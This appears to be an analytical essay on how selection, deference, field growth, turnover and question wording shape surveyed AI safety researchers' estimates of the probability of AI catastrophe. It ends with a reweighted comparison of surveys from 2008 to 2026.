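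In 2023 a forecaster who put the chance of catastrophe at about 10% applied the filter argument to the whole debate, saying that a small, intelligent community had spent a great deal of time on arguments that AI is dangerous and no community had put as much effort into arguments against. One of the forecaster's colleagues compared this with Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders of the faith far outnumber full-time opponents. People whose first reaction is that the risk is below one in a million will usually work on something else, so the best sceptical case may never get written.

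A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who considered the risk extremely high, replied that every widespread claim is subject to some selection. People probably assert twelve-syllable sentences slightly less often than eleven-syllable ones, but they can still judge whether such sentences are true. The researcher argued that after decades of debate with advocates on both sides, selection mostly means that readers must search a little longer for the best arguments. The researcher also thought that the AI industry, which is much larger than the safety community, had an incentive to argue that AI is not dangerous. The forecaster responded that MIRI employed this researcher in communications, while no equivalent institute paid anyone to argue the sceptical side.

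The MIRI researcher's reply is more persuasive for someone who can weigh the arguments directly, and look up any that are missing, than for someone who treats a survey average as evidence. Sentence length is unrelated to whether a sentence is true, but in Trammell's filter people leave because of what they think of the claim. The remaining group is therefore skewed on the opinion that a survey measures, and the survey's organiser can't easily find the people who left.

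### Weighing the risk against the cost of the job

People also need a reason to change careers. Working on AI safety can mean giving up a higher salary, a secure job or the respect of colleagues. Most academics dismissed alignment research until recently, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

In a simple model, people join the field when their credence in catastrophe is above a threshold that depends on how much they would give up by joining. Suppose the credences of everyone who might join are spread evenly from 0% to 60%. With a threshold of 30%, those who join have credences from 30% to 60%, with an average of 45%. If better pay and more secure jobs lower the threshold to 10%, members' credences range from 10% to 60% and the average falls to 35%, although nobody has changed their mind.

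Now suppose the threshold stays at 30% but everyone's credence rises by 10 points, so the pool runs from 10% to 70%. Members now range from 30% to 70% and average 50%, only 5 points higher than before. The average among existing members has risen from 45% to 55%, but people who used to be between 20% and 30% have also joined, and they are now between 30% and 40%.

| Scenario | Credences in the pool | Threshold | Stayers' mean | Entrants' mean | Field's mean |
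|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0% to 60% | 30% | – | – | 45% |
| Jobs improve | 0% to 60% | 10% | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| Everyone rises 10 points | 10% to 70% | 30% | 55% | 35% | 50% |
| Everyone rises 10 points and jobs improve | 10% to 70% | 20% | 55% | 30% | 45% |

In the third row, entrants make up a quarter of the field, so the formula for splitting a change in the mean gives a composition effect of 0.25 × (35 − 55), or −5 points. The effect is negative even though every entrant joined because they had become more worried. In the last row, everyone has again become 10 points more worried, but the field's average is unchanged.

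The field's average estimate can fall because outsiders have become more worried. For example, an AI incident that safety researchers had fully expected might leave existing members' average at 45% but raise every outsider's estimate by 10 percentage points. If the outsiders who now pass the 30% threshold average 35% and make up a quarter of the enlarged field, its average drops to 42.5%. A reader who saw only the two averages might conclude that the incident had reassured the experts.

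Falling estimates have a similar effect if people leave when they no longer meet the threshold. Suppose all members in the first row lower their estimates by 10 points. Those who drop below 30% leave, and the others range from 30% to 50% and average 40%. The average has fallen by 5 points, half as much as each person's estimate.

The exact figures depend on the assumption that credences are evenly spread, but a lower threshold can't raise the members' average under any distribution. The model leaves out people who join because they like the technical problems or the pay, and people who stay away because they think catastrophe is so likely that safety work is pointless. Career decisions also depend on how much people think their own work would reduce the risk. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% and thinks the problem is solvable may be keener to join than someone at 50% who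 doesn't.

Selection also lowers the average estimate among people who stay out. In the starting example, the whole pool averages 30%, the members average 45% and the people who stay out average 15%. Half of the 30-point gap between the two groups comes from worried people joining, and half from their absence among the outsiders. Worried people may also avoid jobs building more powerful AI, which would lower the average among other AI researchers.

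AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* applies similar reasoning to forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with human-level abilities across many tasks, expected it roughly two decades earlier than other AI researchers did. AI Impacts suggests that selection bias is probably no larger than this gap, and that part of the gap comes from bias among the other researchers. It can't rule out that AGI researchers know more.

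### Beliefs that change after joining

The same activities can recruit people and change their minds. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, the ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, begins with an imagined computer science student who joins a student group, reads books such as *Superintelligence* and finds online forums on the subject. According to Transformer, many of today's most prominent researchers credit the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, with shaping their decision to enter the field. A survey that first reaches such people after they have found a job can't measure how much of their concern came from the reading and how much they already had.

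Experiments that assign people their reading give some idea of how it affects their views. For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts showed members of the public arguments that AI is risky. In the main round, 20% of participants raised their probability of catastrophe, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. In an earlier round that listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their probability and 7 raised it. New researchers' estimates may therefore depend a good deal on whether they also read counterarguments.

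Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) reported small increases in concern after participants read essays on AI risk, and about two-thirds of the increase remained a month later. Concern rose about as much among people with only a little prior familiarity with the subject as among better-informed participants. Participants spent far less time on the subject than safety researchers, who study it for months or years.

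Newcomers may also adopt their colleagues' estimates without studying the evidence themselves. Suppose 100 researchers would each put the chance of catastrophe at 10% on their own, but they average that with the 30% estimate of a forecaster they respect. They all report 20%. If the forecaster moves to 50%, they all report 30%, so a survey of the group shows a 10-point rise even though none of them has reconsidered the evidence. A new member who arrives with an estimate of 10% and averages it with the forecaster's also moves to 30%.

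A survey provides some evidence of such deference in forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. In October 2022, 91 users of two forums answered questions about whose views they followed on this topic. Respondents often named themselves, but also a few prominent forecasters. One commenter on the results admitted that two well-known forecasts had largely shaped their own view, even though they would have given those forecasts less weight if they were seeing them for the first time. The survey may understate deference, because people with independent views may have been more willing to take part.

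Social pressure can change what people say even if it doesn't change what they believe. Salvaggio (2025), a critic of the field, writes from personal experience in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* that people who raise doubts in policy discussions of AI risk tend to apologise for sounding sceptical and insist that they aren't. The forecaster who applied the filter argument suspected something similar after noticing that people often raised their estimates after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the community lives.

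The MIRI researcher thought that wider society pushes people harder in the opposite direction. The idea that AI might kill everyone sounds like science fiction, and having friends who take it seriously can make it easier to think about properly. The researcher also suggested that the incentives had changed. Around 2010, effective altruists had reason to play down the risk because worrying about it sounded eccentric. By 2023, many of the movement's leaders and funders were worried, and a medium-sized estimate was the respectable one. If members adjust their answers to fit in, this change would raise the average estimate among both existing and new members, even without new evidence about AI.

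Surveys of effective altruists, a group that overlaps with safety researchers, suggest that people's priorities change after they join. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019 Cause Prioritization* asked whether respondents had switched causes since joining the movement. Of those who had, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and existential risk. These figures leave out people who quit the movement, and people can switch causes without raising their estimate of catastrophe.

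Newcomers don't always differ from veterans in the same direction, so a gap measured in one year may not persist. According to *Have EA priorities changed over time?* (2017), newcomers were less favourable to global poverty as a cause than veterans were in the 2015 survey, but more favourable in 2017.

### Familiarity and concern among AI experts

The 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tests whether people who know more about safety research are more worried. Its author, Severin Field, emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Of the respondents, 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also supported the study.

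Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from safety research and four from machine learning. They then rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". The survey software randomly assigned each person one of four passages to read before rating the statements again. Three passages warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Only 87 people continued past the reading.

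One of the safety terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. According to the study's abstract, 21% of experts had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, and the remaining 16% or so knew a little about it, so considerably more than 21% had heard of it.

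People who knew the term better were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Among respondents familiar with it, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of other respondents.

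Severin Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The results fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if people who were already worried had sought out the research. Slate Star Codex's experiment found a stronger correlation, 0.47, between familiarity with AI and concern about it, and the write-up proposes the reverse, that people study AI because they think it matters. Having friends in the safety community could also lead someone both to learn the jargon and to worry, even if neither caused the other.

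The mix of respondents may explain part of the correlation between familiarity with the terminology and concern about catastrophe. On a five-point scale, safety researchers rated the statement that risks are overstated 1.6 on average, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. Adding a few fellows who know the terminology and worry about catastrophe to a sample of conference authors would create this correlation even if it existed in neither group. People interested in safety may also have been more willing to answer.

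Random assignment of the passages could have shown whether reading causes concern. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. With 87 people divided among four passages, each group had only about 22, too few to detect a small effect. The effect of a few minutes of reading is also weak evidence about the effect of working in the field for years.

Familiarity and worry don't go together in every group. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss) found that the most engaged respondents to the effective altruism survey gave AI risk a higher priority. But *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) found no significant link between prior exposure to the arguments and initial estimates among people attending a talk at Harvard. People who attend such a talk have already shown an interest, so selection may have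 removed a difference that exists in the wider public.

### Separating selection from influence

Organisers could measure selection by asking people for their estimates before they join. Suppose applicants to a safety fellowship put the probability of catastrophe at 35% on average, while students on the same degree courses who didn't apply put it at 15%. Working in the field couldn't have caused that gap, although some applicants may already have picked up the field's views from student groups.

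Suppose that accepted and rejected applicants to a fellowship both start with an average estimate of a 35% chance of catastrophe. A year later, the fellows average 45% and the rejected applicants 38%. News and other outside events might explain the 3-point rise among rejected applicants, and membership might explain the other 7 points among the fellows. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if selectors prefer applicants who are likely to become more worried, but reasonable if they choose by lottery among equally qualified candidates.

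Asking respondents when they joined is easier than following them over time, but less conclusive. If people with five years in the field put the chance of catastrophe at 40% on average and newcomers put it at 25%, the veterans may have become more worried through their work. They may also have joined when the career required greater sacrifices, which only very worried people were willing to make, or less worried people who joined when they did may have left. Following each year's entrants, including those who leave, would help to separate these explanations.

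To measure deference, a survey organiser could ask respondents for both their independent estimate and the one they hold after considering other people's views. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends that people say whose forecasts they rely on and how they reached their own, and extends the advice to p(doom). Comparing the same people's anonymous and public answers could reveal social pressure. Trammell's filter is the hardest of these effects to measure because the organiser would have to find people who lost interest after the first argument. Introductory AI safety courses would be a good place to start, if the course staff surveyed everyone who enrolled and not only those who finished.

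## How fast the field has grown and who has left

Most of the people who worked on AI safety in 2025 had probably not worked on it in 2022. Stephen McAleese estimated the size of the field in both years. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) gives about 300 people in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy and governance. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives about 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work. These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each work half-time on safety count as one.

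| Kind of work | 2022 | 2025 | Minimum share of newcomers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 50% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 80% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 64% |

The last column gives the share of newcomers if nobody left, and any departures would make that share larger. Non-technical work also grew from 25% to 45% of the field. If governance researchers are less worried than technical ones, as in the earlier example of Simpson's paradox, that shift alone would have lowered the average estimate of catastrophe.

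### How reliable the headcounts are

For the 2022 count, McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excludes subjects such as bias and self-driving cars. McAleese listed organisations and estimated their staff numbers from web pages, LinkedIn, publications and conversations with employees. A search of recent authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, added about 80 people. In 2025 McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites. The final figure for each organisation was "an intuitive guess".

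Readers found errors in both counts. In 2022 they pointed out that most Alignment Forum authors already appeared under their employers, and that two of the non-technical organisations had no full-time researchers. One reader thought the non-technical total was nearer 55 than 93. McAleese corrected many entries but kept the rounded figure of 100. In 2025 a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said the center had 18 technical staff, not 10, and another reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, not 30.

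Some of the apparent growth comes from looser counting. The 2022 count, after readers' corrections, included 4 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. The 2025 count included 25, and a researcher at the centre replied that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the relevant risks. Looser counting would help explain why the non-technical total rose fivefold in three years, or about 71% a year, while McAleese's own model of growth since 2010 gives about 30% a year.

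McAleese agreed with a critic that the counts cover staff at AI safety organisations, and so exclude academics who do similar work without calling it AI safety. The counts also omit several Chinese groups. Kidd, who runs the research fellowship MATS, estimates that the field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time equivalents.

The 64% figure would be unaffected if both counts missed the same fraction of the field, but the first may have missed a larger fraction. A reader noticed that the 2025 analysis shows over 100 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2022 analysis showed fewer than 50. McAleese attributed the difference partly to the newer model's assumption that each organisation has always had its present number of staff, which inflates the early years, and partly to the newer list including more organisations. Some of the 700 apparent newcomers may therefore have already been working on safety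 in 2022, at organisations McAleese had not yet found.

In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) also estimated about 400 people, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. If the 2025 figure of 1,100 is right, the minimum share of newcomers is 82% with a starting point of 200 people but only 9% with a starting point of 1,000.

In McAleese's 2025 tables, about 430 of the 1,100 people work at organisations that opened in 2023 or later. Some of them moved there from older employers, so they aren't all new to the field. But a survey that reused a 2022 list of employers would miss roughly 40% of the field.

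### Safety papers at machine-learning conferences

The number of published papers has grown much faster than headcounts. The project that found about 2,300 safety papers at three machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) also counted them by year.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
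| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% |

The growth of the conferences explains little of the rise in safety papers. If safety had kept its 2019 share of conference papers, there would have been about 41 in 2025 instead of 744.

A language model sorted all 55,794 accepted papers by title and abstract into four classes: safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The project's organisers acknowledge that the line between safety and the neighbouring classes is unclear. The same model classified papers from every year using the same instructions, so its standard shouldn't have drifted over time.

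However, researchers may have changed how they describe similar work. *You should go to ML conferences* reports that safety concerns are now part of the stated motivation for hundreds of papers. Adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to fool a model, was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022. A researcher who has worked on it for a decade might once have presented a new attack as a puzzle about image recognition and might now present a similar one as a danger in deployed chatbots. A classifier that sees only the abstract could count the second paper as safety research but not the first.

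The count is of papers, so it can't show how many authors are new. The jump from 101 papers to 370 in one year is some evidence that existing researchers changed their topic or their wording, since training a new researcher usually takes several years. The 2024 papers name their authors publicly, so someone could test this by looking up what those people had published before.

Most of the growth came from outside the organisations that surveys of safety researchers usually cover. In 2019, 5 of the 9 papers had a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text (16%) had one. The project's organisers estimate that they missed about a tenth of such links, too few to change these shares much.

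### Routes into the field

Training fellowships are now a common way for researchers to enter the field. One of them, MATS, pairs newcomers with established researchers for about three months. MATS says it trained 446 fellows in its first four years. In 2026 it moved from two cohorts a year to three. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, and MATS made about 120 offers.

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people would graduate from research fellowships in 2026, about twice McAleese's figure for the entire field a year earlier. Many graduates won't find a job in safety, and the estimate counts some more than once. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* (Clay) found that 21.5% of 647 alumni of nine fellowships had done at least one other fellowship. Only 12.4% had done one beforehand, so most were new to fellowships.

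The number of jobs in AI safety has grown more slowly than interest in them. Kidd (2025) reports in *AI safety undervalues founders* that applications to MATS were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year, while the number of working researchers grew by a factor of 1.25. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

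Governments and AI companies also recruit directly. In McAleese's 2025 tables, the UK AI Security Institute has 75 people, the European AI Office 50 and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation 10. None of the three existed in 2022, and together they make up about 12% of the field. The tables list 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Readers found the Anthropic and DeepMind figures surprisingly low, and McAleese acknowledged that including staff who work on safety only some of the time could raise them considerably.

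These routes probably select for different beliefs. A civil servant may join a government institute as the next step in a technology policy career, with no strong view about extinction. In the threshold model described earlier, such people give up little by joining, so they need not be very worried. Kidd suggests that the cautious temperament that makes people worry about AI differs from the temperament that makes them start organisations. If so, the founders of new safety groups may be less worried than the researchers they hire, but Kidd offers this as an opinion, without data.

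Fierce competition for places does not necessarily select for newcomers who are more or less worried about catastrophe. For its empirical research track in 2026, MATS scored applicants on research skills (50%), technical execution (35%) and soft skills (15%). Applicants' views about catastrophe did not count towards the score, but mentors made the final choice and may have considered those views.

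Some evidence suggests that fellows and students arrive already interested in AI safety. Thomas-Walters notes that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. A former course organiser at BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, wrote that people enrol because they already care about the topic. MATS records how long applicants have engaged with AI safety, which could help distinguish recent converts from people with a long-standing interest. But interest is a poor guide to how likely someone thinks catastrophe is, because a person who puts the chance at 5% and one who puts it at 60% could both have followed the subject for years. The organisers of a series of alignment hackathons surveyed participants' attitudes to AI safety before and after some events, but offered the results to other researchers privately.

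### How many people leave

Most published retention figures cover people who finished a fellowship. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 78% of those who replied were doing alignment research (49% in a job or internship and 29% independently). Only 46% of alumni replied, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were doing alignment research, to 90%, if all of them were. A later survey drew 123 replies, and MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to answer it.

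Clay found a similar rate of about 80% across the nine fellowships, using LinkedIn profiles rather than survey responses. The figure also relies on a quick judgement about who counted as working in safety, and on some help from AI tools. Clay estimates that the profiles cover between a third and a half of all alumni. People who left the field may be less likely to list a safety fellowship, which would make retention look too high. The sample also includes people who were still in a fellowship and had not yet had a chance to leave.

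Thomas-Walters audited 17 training programmes and found that only two published the response rate behind their claims about outcomes. BlueDot reports that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define these roles or say how many graduates the percentage is based on.

Even a perfect alumni survey wouldn't measure how many established researchers leave. A fellow who returns to a software job after three months never became established in the field, so this is more a failure to enter the field than a departure from it.

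Studies of effective altruists come closer to measuring departures, although most of those people don't work on AI. *More empirical data on value drift* (Todd, 2020) reviewed six estimates of how many highly engaged members drop out, and put the rate at about 20% over five years for people as involved as the staff of effective altruist organisations. A reader who pooled the estimates with a statistical model got 23%, with a 90% interval from 5% to 41%. A separate check found that about six of 129 online conference attendees (4.7%) had left, which is close to Todd's annual rate.

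Losses are larger and harder to measure among less committed people. *EA Survey 2018* cites figures from Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate part of their income. Each year 1.7% left and another 4.7% stopped replying, which implies that about 74% remain after four or five years. Survey data on when people joined the movement suggest about 60%, and matching email addresses between surveys gives only 16%, largely because people change their addresses. Wildeford notes that some people withdraw from the community but continue the same kind of work. Some of these studies would count a safety researcher who stops going to effective altruist events as a loss, while McAleese would count them as having stayed.

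Applying these rates to the 400 people of 2022 shows how little the uncertainty about leavers affects the share of newcomers.

| Share of the 2022 field gone by 2025 | Stayers | Newcomers' share of the 2025 field |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 64% |
| 12.5% (Todd's rate over three years) | 350 | 68% |
| 20% (as among fellowship alumni) | 320 | 71% |
| 40% (as in the survey of effective altruists) | 240 | 78% |

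Some researchers left because their employer closed. McAleese lists three technical groups, with about 25 people in total, that ended in 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI's technical research programme and an alignment group at New York University. The 2020 and 2021 surveys both sampled the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, so anyone repeating them now would lose part of the original sample, even if all those researchers had found other safety jobs. McAleese also lists MIRI in the non-technical table, because it turned to advocacy.

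Companies have also disbanded safety teams. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, had about 20 members in 2023. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 after both of the team's leaders resigned. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. These closures don't show how many people left the field, since companies often move members of disbanded teams to other teams and rival employers hire them.

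### Why people leave

The field's average estimate of catastrophe rises when people with low estimates leave because they think the risk is overstated, and falls when people with high estimates leave in despair. Suppose an eighth of the field leaves, and the people who remain estimate the chance of catastrophe at 20% on average. If the leavers' average was 5%, the field's mean rises by about 2 points. If it was 60%, the mean falls by 5 points.

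A third group leaves because they think their employer is careless about safety. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote when he resigned that safety at the company had taken second place to products. He joined Anthropic the same month to continue the same kind of research. A move like this doesn't change the field's average estimate of the risk of catastrophe, but it would lower the average in a survey that invited OpenAI's staff and not Anthropic's, because the survey would lose a worried respondent.

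Other people leave for reasons unrelated to AI. *Empirical data on value drift*, an informal study of committed effective altruists, found no single cause, though it often found a life change, such as a first job, a new city, marriage or children. In AI safety, the shortage of jobs is probably another common cause. These departures would leave the average estimate about the same, unless the people who left happened to be more or less worried than those who stayed.

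In the same study, about 30% of the more involved people drifted away, compared with about 60% of the less involved. The most engaged effective altruists also tend to give AI risk a higher priority, so leavers may on the whole have been less worried than stayers, in which case their departure would have raised the average estimate a little. This inference is weak because it relies on two studies of a different group, and neither measured how likely leavers thought a catastrophe was.

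Among MATS alumni, moves from safety research to building more capable AI seem to be rare. One respondent to the 2024 survey, or 1.4%, reported working on AI capabilities. MATS later listed three such alumni, two of whom helped train new models at Anthropic. One of those two described the job as "Alignment and pretraining", so arguably never left safety research. According to Clay, about 30 of the 647 fellows, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. These moves don't show what people believed. Someone may join a company because they are no longer worried, or because they are very worried and think they can do more good from inside it.

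Departures can also hide a change of mind. Suppose all 400 people in a field put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and 50 of them are later persuaded that it is only 2% and leave. A second survey would still find an average of 20% among the remaining 350, while a study that had followed all 400 would find about 18%. The decomposition can't recover this drop, because it uses leavers' estimates from the first survey, which were also 20%. If people instead leave as they lose hope, repeated surveys would miss a rise.

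### What the records leave unmeasured

These records supply the weights in the decomposition formula but not the beliefs. Entrants made up roughly two-thirds of the field in 2025, and leavers perhaps an eighth in 2022, although both figures are uncertain. At those weights, a 10-point gap between entrants and stayers would move the field's average by nearly 7 points, while the same gap between leavers and stayers would move it by little more than 1. Entrants' beliefs are therefore the most useful thing to find out about the field's composition.

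MATS and similar programmes could easily ask new fellows for an estimate of the chance of catastrophe on the first day, when they have already secured their places and have less reason to give the answer they think a selector wants. One MATS cohort of about 120 people would provide twice as many answers as the survey at the February 2026 summit.

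## Surveys of safety researchers from 2008 to 2026

At least seven surveys of people concerned with AI risk took place between 2008 and 2026, but no two put the same question to the same organisations. The earliest was an informal poll at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, summarised in the five-page *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). Three narrower surveys came between those of 2021 and 2026. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* went to people familiar with AI governance. Conjecture, an AI safety company, surveyed its own staff. AE Studio, a company interested in neglected approaches to alignment, surveyed alignment researchers it recruited on internet forums.

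| Date | People sampled | Invited and answering | Outcome in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Participants at the Oxford conference | Not reported | Superintelligent AI kills everyone before 2100 | 5% | Not reported |
| August 2020 | Staff of 12 named organisations, some independent researchers | 75 of 135 (56%) | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
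| | | | The same, within 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| May 2021 | Staff of six organisations, recent leavers from OpenAI | 44 of about 117 (38%) | Future drastically worse for lack of technical safety research | 20% | 30% |
| | | | Future drastically worse because AI does not do what its deployers intended | 30% | 40% |
| October–November 2022 | People knowledgeable about AI governance | 107 of 229 (47%) | Existential catastrophe from AI | Not in the public summary | Not in the public summary |
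| April 2023 | Staff of Conjecture | 23 answered | Extinction or similar disempowerment because humans can't control AI | 70% | 59% |
| | | | The same outcome from AI, including misuse | 80% | 71% |
| April 2024 | Alignment researchers recruited on forums | About 125 answered | Statements about the field, on agreement scales | – | – |
| February 2026 | People attending the Summit on Existential Security | 59 answered and agreed to publication | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, any cause | 25% | 34% |

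In date order, the median estimates were 5%, 10%, 20% or 30%, 70% or 80%, and 25%. A single community's opinion is unlikely to have changed in this way, so much of the change must come from who answered and how the organisers asked the question.

### The 2008 conference and three narrower surveys

Participants at the 2008 conference considered many kinds of disaster, including pandemics, nuclear war and nanotechnology, and probably few of them worked on AI. Their median estimate for extinction by superintelligent AI was 5%, the same as for extinction by molecular nanotechnology weapons. Their median for AI killing at least a billion people was also 5%, so they seem to have thought that an AI disaster on that scale would leave no survivors. For nuclear war, the median fell from 10% for a billion deaths to 1% for extinction.

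Sandberg and Bostrom excluded blank answers from the calculation, though they noted that some people may have left a blank to mean zero. If so, the true median was below 5%. They did not report how many people answered, so nobody can calculate a margin of error for the 2008 figure.

The 2022 governance survey had the most respondents of any survey with a question about the probability of catastrophe. Rethink Priorities put the results in a shared folder, with a policy on how readers may pass them on, but its public summary doesn't include an average. An average would be useful because governance and other non-technical staff have been the fastest-growing part of the field.

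Conjecture's figures are the highest. It asked its staff a question from earlier public surveys, about "human inability to control future advanced A.I. systems" causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A reader of the results recalled that the company's founder put the chance of doom at about 90% and had started it to work on alignment, believing that little time remained. Because people tend to join organisations whose leaders share their outlook, the reader would have expected numbers like these whatever the true level of danger. The reader added that the same figures from Facebook employees would have been much stronger evidence.

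The same Conjecture staff answered both questions, and they consistently gave a higher estimate for the broader one, which covered misuse as well as loss of control. In the 2020 and 2021 surveys, the broader question received the lower estimate, but each survey had a different group of respondents.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* has no average probability to compare with the others, because respondents rated statements on five-point scales, but it has useful information about turnover. Only about 40% of the alignment researchers it surveyed had been in the field for two years or more. If they were typical, about 60% of the researchers in the field in April 2024 had joined after the 2020 and 2021 surveys. Recruiting through forums may have attracted newcomers, so 60% could be too high, but it is close to the headcount-based estimate that about two-thirds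 of the field in 2025 had joined since 2022.

AE Studio also asked respondents to guess what their colleagues thought. They correctly guessed which research topics the community favoured, but wrongly expected most colleagues to predict human-level AI within five years (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, May 2024). The field was growing fast at the time, and the typical alignment researcher had probably met only a small part of it. An insider's impression that "everyone is more worried now" is therefore weak evidence of a trend.

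### Nine months between two surveys

The August 2020 and May 2021 surveys are the best pair to compare because they took place nine months apart, covered four of the same organisations, and were run by people who discussed the difference in public. The mean estimate rose from 23% in 2020 to 30% on the 2021 question about safety research and 40% on the 2021 question about AI systems not doing what their deployers intended.

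Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* notes that the 2020 organisers surveyed people who work on safety and governance, whereas earlier surveys had polled AI experts in general. The 2021 organiser chose a similar population to the 2020 one, so a large difference in results was unexpected. One reader, who kept a database of about 15 earlier estimates, found that the 2021 results were roughly the fourth highest. The reader was surprised that the estimates of 44 people, many from the same organisations as the earlier forecasters, were not closer to the middle.

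The published means understate the difference because the 2020 question also counted misuse and war. Respondents in 2020 divided their probability among several scenarios, and the median respondent put 50% on three in which misaligned systems gain control or influence. Half of the 2020 mean of 23% is about 12%, a rough figure for the kind of catastrophe covered by the 2021 question on intentions. The figure would be somewhat higher if some of the "other scenarios" also involved misalignment. By this estimate, the mean more than tripled in nine months.

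This is partly because more people from MIRI answered in 2021. Among respondents who named an employer, MIRI staff were 1 of 43 in 2020 (2.3%) and 5 of 27 in 2021 (18.5%). The five MIRI staff averaged 80% on the 2021 question about intentions (their answers were 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%), while the other 22 respondents who named an employer averaged 27.8%.

Reweighting shows what the 27 would have averaged if MIRI had made up the same share as in 2020:

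- as answered: 0.185 × 80 + 0.815 × 27.8 = 37.4%
- with MIRI's 2020 share: 0.023 × 80 + 0.977 × 27.8 = 29.0%

Four extra people from one institute would therefore account for about 8 points. The 2021 organiser published every answer in anonymised form, so anyone can repeat the calculation for both questions and for the whole sample. The "whole sample" rows below cover 43 people, because one respondent gave ranges instead of single numbers. These rows rest on the assumption that nobody who left the employer blank worked at MIRI.

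| 2021 question and group | Mean as answered | Mean with MIRI's 2020 share | Median as answered | Median with MIRI's 2020 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions, 27 who named an employer | 37% | 29% | 30% | 30% |
| Intentions, whole sample | 40% | 36% | 30% | 30% |
| Research, 27 who named an employer | 28% | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Research, whole sample | 30% | 26% | 20% | 15% |

Reweighting moves the means much closer to the 2020 figure of 23%, and the mean of the 27 people's answers to the research question falls slightly below it. The medians barely change. If four of the five MIRI answers to the question on intentions had been 40% instead of 70% or more, the median of the 27 would still have been 30%. People usually quote the median from these surveys, so MIRI's larger share can't explain the best-known version of the rise, from 10% to 30%.

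The difference in medians is also unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the median of the 27 answers runs from 15% to 50%, which excludes 10%. The reweighted mean of 29% has a standard error of about 4 points, so the remaining 6-point gap between it and the 2020 mean could be chance. The 17-point gap between it and the rough figure of 12% for misalignment alone is too large to be chance.

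### People who left their employer blank

Seventeen of the 44 respondents in 2021 did not name an employer. Sixteen of them gave single numbers on the question about intentions, and these averaged 45%, compared with 28% among respondents who named an employer other than MIRI. Some of the 17 may have worked at MIRI and preferred not to say so.

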